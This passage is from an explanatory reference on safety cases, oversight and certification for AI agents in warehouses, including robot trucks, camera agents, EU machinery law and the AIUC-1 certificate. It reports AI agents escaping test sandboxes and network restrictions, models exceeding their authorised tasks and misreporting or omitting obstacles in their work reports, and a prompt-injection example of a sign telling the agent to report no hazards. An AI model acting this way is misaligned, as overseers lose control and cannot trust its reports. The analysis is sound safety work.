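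The true position could be better, because the developer may have tested some code by hand, which the logs don't show. It could also be worse, because the software recognised only that a check had run and so counted failed checks as proof. The result also depends on what counts as a check. The first version of the classifier found no check in an uncorrected 42.1 per cent of exchanges. The fourth, which also recognised checks such as opening the finished page in a browser, found none in 25.1 per cent. Nobody has yet granted an agent autonomy under these gates and then counted what went wrong.

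Separating claims from proof is still worth copying. A truck's message that it has delivered a pallet is only a claim until a barcode scan at the destination proves it. In the same sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded, so a log that recorded each edit when the agent requested it would have contained about one false entry in 90. The truck's log should therefore record both what the VLA commanded and where the wheel and sensor data show the truck went.

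The site also has to keep the whole log. Some monitoring tools read back only the first 2 megabytes of each file after a restart, and almost half of the data in the 45 sessions lay beyond that point. Khan and K S stored their logs in a chain, in which each entry contains a code computed from the one before, so a later alteration breaks the chain. The chain took up a fifth of the space of the raw logs, mostly because it left out the content of messages and files. A camera agent's log would have to include more, since an investigator needs the clip.

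### How much a human supervisor adds

The truck has 10⁻⁵ dangerous events an hour, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁶. If a supervisor with a stop button prevented nine in ten of them, the rate would fall to the limit.

The supervisor would have to act only when the protective stop failed, about once in 100,000 hours. After every other unsafe command, one every 100 hours, the truck would stop by itself, and the supervisor would learn to trust it. When the stop did fail, a truck travelling at 1.5 metres a second would reach a person 2 metres away in 1.3 seconds. Nobody can responsibly assume that the supervisor would prevent nine in ten collisions under those conditions, so the safety case should give the supervisor no credit for preventing them.

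Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have told the US standards institute NIST that users get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve them without looking. Anthropic's data on how people use its agents are more encouraging. Experienced users let more actions through automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. This works if they are watching and the mistake is visible, but neither condition holds for a missed hazard.

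Often nobody is watching the agent. Khan and K S counted 195 times when the developer returned to a session after more than 30 minutes without activity, with a median gap of two and a half hours. Such a gap is harmless when the agent has only written code that someone can still reject, but a truck could make dozens of deliveries before anyone checked on it.

An alarm doesn't guarantee a quick response either. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Where harm can follow within seconds, the alarm has to stop the agent automatically.

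People are more useful when they have time and something definite to examine. A safety manager can compare a report with its clip, work out why the truck braked hard, or decide that an agent should lose a level of autonomy. A site should still measure the manager's performance, as it would for any other safeguard. For example, it can plant one false report a day among the 60 that the manager reads. If the manager rejects 27 of the 30 false reports planted over six weeks, the detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 73 to 98 per cent. The site should also run the test at the end of shifts and repeat it after several quiet months, when trust in the agent is likely to be highest.

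### Withdrawal, return and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's several withdrawals in 2026 show how hard it is to apply such rules. In July its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August after setting new safety requirements.

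A warehouse would need this kind of staged return. But the chatbot incident followed less than four weeks later, and OpenAI again paused work with its most capable models. The July measures hadn't closed every gap in the network, so a barrier outside the model also needs testing by people who try to get through it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since resumed training with internet access cut off.

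In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It had, however, become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says OpenAI still finds it difficult to balance this persistence with staying within the authorised task. A self-driving truck could have the same fault if it squeezed past a barrier that staff had put there for a reason in order to reach its destination.

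The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had shown no sign of this in a test designed to find it. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on one test of staying within scope therefore didn't carry over to another test, or to the next version.

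OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. An agent's own report of its work shift is therefore poor evidence for keeping it in service, and the site should monitor the agent through separate software and sensors.

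Shelving the model is evidence that a company can enforce a release gate despite commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about the gate itself, because OpenAI's head of safety systems said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and gave no figure. Outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6.2 met the same bar. A warehouse should write down its limits before the trial starts and give them to someone who does not depend on the agent's success.

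### Changes that void the evidence

Before changing anything about the agent or the site, the operator has to work out which parts of the safety case the change affects:

| Change | Evidence that no longer counts | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or further training | All results for the agent, including its cut-offs for abstaining | Saved clips or simulator runs, then shadow operation |
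| Reworded prompt or rule | The same, because some models do much worse with new wording | Saved clips, then shadow operation if the answers differ |
| New tool or permission | The list of what can go wrong | The hazard analysis, then tests of the new action |
| A camera moved or replaced, or a different frame rate | Results for that camera | New clips from it, with and without hazards |
| New racks, routes, lighting or traffic rules | Results for that area, including the coverage of the radio tags | Staged near misses, and stop tests at every new blind corner |
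| New brakes, heavier loads or new scanner software | Results for the protective stop | Tests of the stop with a dummy |

The rows for the model and the brakes show why it is useful to separate the two layers. The 3,000 tests of the stop remain valid when the VLA is replaced, and new brakes don't require another 3,000 hours of observing the VLA's steering, provided the truck handles as before. The calculation that combines the two sets of results still has to be redone. If an updated VLA gives an unsafe command every 20 hours instead of every 100, the truck has five times as many dangerous events, even though the stop hasn't changed.

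Some changes happen without anyone at the site deciding on them. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers may update it overnight, so the contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. A cleaner may knock a camera, or a new stack of pallets may block half its view. Every morning, software can compare each camera's picture with a reference picture and run the agent on a few dozen saved clips to check whether its answers have changed. Since the answers can vary a little by chance, the site should record the normal variation first.

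Agents that remember earlier work can start to behave differently without any software update. If the camera agent stores notes about which alarms the manager rejected, a few careless rejections might teach it to ignore a real hazard at one crossing. The operator can clear the memory after each shift, or save a copy of the tested state and restore it when the results drift from those in testing.

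The operator should also keep the last approved version ready to run. If misses increase after an update, the operator can return to that version, whose evidence is still valid. This doesn't work if a change to the site caused the increase. If someone has moved the racks, for example, the old version's results come from a different layout, and both versions have to go back to shadow operation.

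## The certificates that exist and what they cover

An operator with a safety case may want an outside body to confirm it. For the robot truck, that body can use long-established machine standards and, from January 2027, an EU law with rules for some uses of machine learning. For the camera agent, a start-up launched a certificate for AI agents in 2025. None of these shows how often an agent fails in use, so a buyer needs to know what each one covers.

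### Standards for predictable machines

Makers of industrial robots work to ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and another covers the application that an integrator builds around it. The equivalent for driverless trucks is ISO 3691-4, which covers the truck and the area where it runs. Both standards use the performance levels described earlier for the parts of the control system that protect people. The level e worked out earlier for a truck moving at 1.5 metres a second is provisional until the maker has checked it against ISO 3691-4, which takes precedence.

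These methods suit the truck's protective stop. An assessor can list the ways the scanner, safety controller and brakes might fail and calculate how often each failure would occur, but cannot do the same for the VLA's learned parameters. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, the standards behind the performance levels, call for defined, traceable and repeatable behaviour. It adds that traditional safety teams may have no experience validating models, that tools for monitoring changing AI behaviour are immature, and that updates get overlooked.

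A certificate based on these standards can therefore be good evidence about the truck's stopping function, but almost none about its steering. A truck could have a level e stopping function even if it steered towards someone every ten minutes.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is based on a safety case for the whole product, including its learned parts. It sets no maximum failure rate, so the maker chooses what rate to claim. One maker could soundly argue that its product causes no more than one dangerous event in a million hours, and another that its product causes no more than one in a thousand. A buyer who knows only that both products conform to UL 4600 could not tell which one has the lower claimed rate.

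### A draft for robots that balance

The truck's protective stop cuts power to the motors to keep people nearby safe. Cutting power to a two-legged robot could make it fall over, and a humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit and injure anyone within about 1.7 metres.

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the committee was still reviewing the text. A vendor who advertises conformity with it is therefore referring to a draft that may change.

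The scope is also narrower than a buyer might expect. It covers humanoids in warehouses closed to the public, but not in shops or freezer stores. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A second part will cover integrating the robots into their applications, so even the finished first part will not establish whether a robot can be used safely in a particular packing area.

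### What EU law requires of machines from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), still gives the original start date of 14 January, before a correction changed it.

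According to that summary, an outside body must assess six categories of product. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether they are sold separately as safety components or built into a machine. The compulsory assessment of a built-in system does not cover the rest of the machine.

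The maker can choose between three procedures, which Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, sets out for VDMA, the German machine builders' association:

- A notified body examines a specimen of the machine type, and the maker then checks that the machines it produces match.
- The maker demonstrates conformity through a full quality-assurance system.
- A notified body examines the individual machine.

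A maker of hundreds of identical trucks would probably choose the type examination. The quality-assurance procedure focuses more on how the maker works, so a buyer should ask which procedure was used for a certificate.

The truck in the earlier safety case might need none of them. Its stop uses a scanner and a simple controller, with no machine learning. Logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people are on a different list, for which outside assessment is not always compulsory. The VLA does use machine learning, but it only steers the truck and plays no part in the stop. A maker could therefore combine a new, poorly understood VLA with a conventional stop without having an outside body examine the VLA.

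That conclusion is less certain if the maker relies on the VLA to avoid people. Under the regulation, a safety function is one that serves a protective measure designed to eliminate or reduce a risk. The earlier safety case relied on the VLA giving no more than one unsafe command in 100 hours. An assessor could reasonably read this as a claim that the VLA's behavior protects people, and so treat that behavior as a safety function.

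The camera agent moves nothing, so it is not machinery. But if a vendor sold it as software that brakes the forklifts whenever it detects someone too close, it would probably count as a safety component, since the regulation's definition includes software.

### The requirements behind the mark

The machine has to meet the regulation's essential health and safety requirements, whoever carries out the assessment. One is that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A VLA will sometimes steer wrongly, so a maker could hardly meet this requirement without a separate way to stop the machine.

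Machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with varying autonomy have to meet further requirements:

- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, which is close to what this reference calls an operating envelope.
- The maker must enable recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
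- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

For all machines, a log must also show each version of the safety software uploaded, for five years after the upload. The regulation requires both kinds of record only so that makers can prove conformity if an authority asks. An operator who wants the same data for a safety case should therefore secure access to it in the purchase contract.

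The regulation also discourages makers from relying on an attendant with a stop button. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them, and designers must avoid requiring operators to concentrate on monitoring for long periods. These rules fit the earlier conclusion that the truck's safety case should give its supervisor no credit for preventing collisions.

These requirements contain no failure rate. If the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective, the maker has to come as close to it as possible. Numbers such as the limit for performance level d come from the standards that makers use to show conformity.

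### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most models learn during training and then work with fixed parameters, and experts disagree about whether these models need an outside assessment.

In a later article, Intertek (2025) argues that they do. It reads the regulation as applying to a system's capabilities, regardless of when the system learned them. A frozen neural network still responds to new situations in ways that nobody programmed, so freezing it does not make it predictable. Intertek attributes this reading to research and "expert interpretations" but names no expert.

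TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) argues instead that the rules on self-evolving behaviour do not cover fully trained systems. Under either reading, the robot truck would have to meet some separate requirements for autonomous mobile machines.

The regulation's wording gives the narrow reading some support. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* identifies two properties of the products that go to notified bodies: machine learning that ensures safety functions, and self-evolving behaviour. If training alone made a model self-evolving, the second property would add nothing to the first. The regulation also requires makers to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour that they can foresee when they put it on the market, which suggests that the behaviour changes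 after the sale.

Recital 55, part of the regulation's introductory text, supports the broad reading. The recital, which Gorenflos López quotes, exempts software that can neither learn nor evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen VLM meets the first condition but arguably not the second, since no programmer specified its response to a crouching worker. Gorenflos López leaves the matter open, describing many possible gradations between the two extremes and hoping that official guidance will settle them.

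Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Intertek sells help with the regulation and would gain customers from the broad reading. TÜV AI.Lab belongs to a group of testing companies that would also gain from the broad reading, so its narrow reading is more credible. But it published the narrow reading in a paper that opposed removing products from the AI Act, and a gap in machinery law supported that argument.

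The wording seems to support the narrow reading, but the purpose of the law supports the broad one. If the camera agent that brakes forklifts runs on a frozen model that fails to detect crouching people, it is dangerous no matter when it learned that fault. A frozen model is also easier to certify, and testing it is more meaningful, because the site uses the same version that the outside body tested. Yet under the narrow reading, the body does not have to test frozen models.

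The European Commission is writing a guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that four chapters were available by November 2026, on subjects such as vibration and protection against tampering. In October the draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from the group writing the guide, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. Even when finished, the guide will not be legally binding. Makers may therefore have to decide how to interpret the regulation before January, and it is safer to treat any learned safety function as needing an outside assessment. They can avoid the dispute by building the safety function without machine learning, as the truck's maker did.

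### When an update becomes a new machine

The Machinery Regulation also covers changes after the sale, including changes to software. Someone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the duties of a manufacturer. A modification is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

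Suppose the truck's vendor installs a planned VLA update, after which the truck gives an unsafe command every 20 hours instead of every 100. The risk is five times as high, but the update is not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned it. If the site's own engineers had installed a different VLA with the same result, the change would have met the first two conditions for a substantial modification. Whether it met the third would depend on whether the truck then needed a new protective device.

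This definition suits a site that bolts a new tool onto an old machine. It is a poor way to judge whether a learned model's test results still hold, because a model can become much worse without anyone adding a guard. An operator should therefore follow the stricter rule from the safety case, under which any new version of the model voids the old version's results. Likewise, if a notified body has examined a learned safety function, the maker has to take a changed version back to it, since it examined only the earlier one.

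### How the Omnibus changed the AI Act for machines

Until July 2026, a machine with a learned safety function was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the detailed requirements of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine.

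The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk systems:

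| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for systems that the AI Act lists by area of use, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

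Machine makers could therefore work for about 18 months under a regulation whose only provisions on learned behaviour are brief. In March, TÜV AI.Lab had warned of a gap of 5 to 10 years if lawmakers moved all 12 groups of product laws out of the AI Act's main regime. It found that only the machinery group had requirements specific to AI. The final law moved only that group and set the Commission a deadline, so the gap should be much shorter than TÜV AI.Lab had warned.

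The dispute over frozen models could also decide who has to meet the new requirements. Under the AI Act's test, as Gorenflos López describes it, AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law governing that product also requires an outside assessment. On the narrow reading, a frozen model in a machine needs no outside assessment, so it would not be high-risk and the requirements due in 2028 would not apply to it.

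The Omnibus also gives notified bodies a list of codes for the kinds of AI they are competent to assess under the AI Act. The list has codes for systems that process images and video, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies, including "Agentic AI". It has no code for machinery because machinery has moved, so a truck maker should ask a notified body for machinery which learned systems it has already assessed.

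### The camera agent under the AI Act

The camera agent could fall under the AI Act by a different route, because the listed areas of use include employment and the management of workers. An agent that only counts near misses at a crossing may fall outside that area, but if the site uses the reports to judge individual drivers, the agent may be high-risk from 2 December 2027.

The site would then have its own duties. Gorenflos López lists several, including assigning competent, trained people to oversee the system, keeping its logs for at least six months, and telling workers before putting the system into use. The oversight duty conflicts with the aim of having nobody review the reports. Reviewing a sample might be enough, but a site should take legal advice before assuming so.

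This would probably not involve an outside certificate, since providers of most systems in the listed areas assess themselves. Older systems may also be exempt. If a vendor lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that improves its agent could therefore face requirements that a competitor selling an old, unimproved agent does not.

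### AIUC-1, a certificate for software agents

AIUC-1 is a certification framework for companies that sell AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025 and presents it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a widely used type of audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data and systems. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes how AIUC-1 works in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

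The framework requires vendors to have more than 50 measures, called controls, in place across six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls address risks such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For the camera agent, a prompt injection could be a sign on a rack telling it to report no hazards.

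Certification involves a yearly audit and quarterly technical tests. The vendor chooses the auditor, who collects evidence and writes a report. AIUC runs the tests itself. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited.

The quarterly tests are an advantage over a certificate that nobody revisits for a year. But a vendor that updates its model every 30 days releases about three versions each quarter, and AIUC may test only one of them. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results.

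He also advises them to find out what the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools, data and conditions of use. A vendor could certify an agent that answers questions about safety manuals, then display the certificate while selling one that watches cameras. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. A written policy on missed hazards would be useful, but it does not reduce the number the agent misses.

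### One company as author, tester and insurer

AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to vendors of certified agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If an agent failed a strict test, AIUC would lose both a certificate and an insurance customer. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

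AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money directly if agents it certified caused losses. This does distinguish AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not have to pay when a bond they had rated defaulted.

But an insurer can make money from a risky agent by charging enough. Suppose a vendor pays 50,000 dollars a year to insure an agent with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 2 million. The expected loss is 20,000 dollars, so the insurer earns 30,000 on average before its other costs. If a better test cost 25,000 dollars a year and halved the risk, it would save the insurer only 10,000. The insurer would have no financial reason to run the test, though a worker whom the agent is supposed to protect might still want it.

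The reply also works only for losses that lead to a claim. If a certified camera agent fails to report a near miss, nobody files a claim. Even if someone is hurt at the same crossing a month later, the claim may go to the employer's insurer. The founders' argument is therefore stronger for an agent that wrongly pays out a customer's money, because that loss appears quickly and is easy to trace.

AIUC could provide better evidence by publishing the insured losses of certified agents alongside those of similar uncertified agents. Until then, buyers can follow Zeltser's suggestion and treat the certificate as useful evidence that someone tested the agent's controls. They should give less weight to the fact that the tester is also the insurer.

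### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation behind the agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. As with ISO 9001, the certificate applies to the organisation, not to a product. Outside bodies accredit the certifiers, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors, so ISO/IEC 42001 has the more independent system of checks in that respect.

But those checks concern management. A vendor could follow its procedure for approving new versions and still approve a camera agent with a recall of 0.60, if it had set 0.60 as the target.

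Zeltser recommends looking for both certificates, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around it. Together they would give a warehouse some assurance about security and how the vendor handles changes. The warehouse would still have to measure how many forklift hazards the agent misses.

### A limit on autonomy

In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a certificate that would cap an agent's autonomy at one of their five levels, which run from operator to observer. To get it, the developer would submit an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent does not exceed that level.

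Suppose a developer wants to certify the camera agent at the approver level, one below observer. The developer might claim that the agent never files an incident report until a manager has approved it. As evidence, the developer could show that the filing tool stays locked until the manager clicks "approve". The outside body could then try to make the agent file a report without approval.

None of this evidence depends on whether the reports are correct. An agent that missed every hazard would pass, because it would file no reports and so would never file one without approval.

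Unsupervised operation would also require an agent at the observer level, which is the highest, so a certificate limiting the agent to that level would rule nothing out. The certificate would be more useful during the approval stage of a release, when a site wants outside evidence that the agent cannot bypass the manager. For unsupervised operation, the trust certificate described earlier would come closer to what the site needs because it includes results from test scenarios, but its pass marks have no proven link to accidents.

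### What each certificate covers

| | What the assessor examines | Main evidence | Treatment of updates | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance level of a protective stop | The parts and software of the stop | Fault analysis, calculated failure rates, checks of the code | A changed stop needs a new assessment | No, only a band for dangerous failures of the stop itself |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | Whatever supports the maker's argument | The maker has to revise the argument | Only if the maker's claim includes one |
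| Outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation | A learned safety function | A type examination, a quality-assurance system or an examination of one machine | A changed function goes back to the notified body, and a log records software versions | No |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor selects | A yearly audit and technical tests | New tests every quarter | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | An audit of the management system | The organisation follows its own procedures | No |
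| Autonomy certificate (proposed) | The agent's highest level of autonomy | An autonomy case and the outside body's tests | A new tool or environment can invalidate it | No |

The performance level comes closest to a failure rate, but it leaves out collisions in which the stop works and the truck still cannot halt in time.

A certifier who assesses a product before its release cannot know its failure rate in use. The rate also depends on the site, since the same truck passes more people in a busy aisle than in an empty one. To state a failure rate, the certifier would have to collect data on incidents and operating hours from many sites after release and update the certificate as the data came in.

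EU law may eventually produce part of this information. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after their sale and reporting serious incidents. But calculating an incident rate also requires the hours of operation. Three reported serious injuries in a year would be one per million hours if the trucks had run for 3 million hours, but ten per million if they had run for 300,000. For the camera agent, even complete incident reports would leave out most of its failures, because the near misses it fails to detect leave no record.
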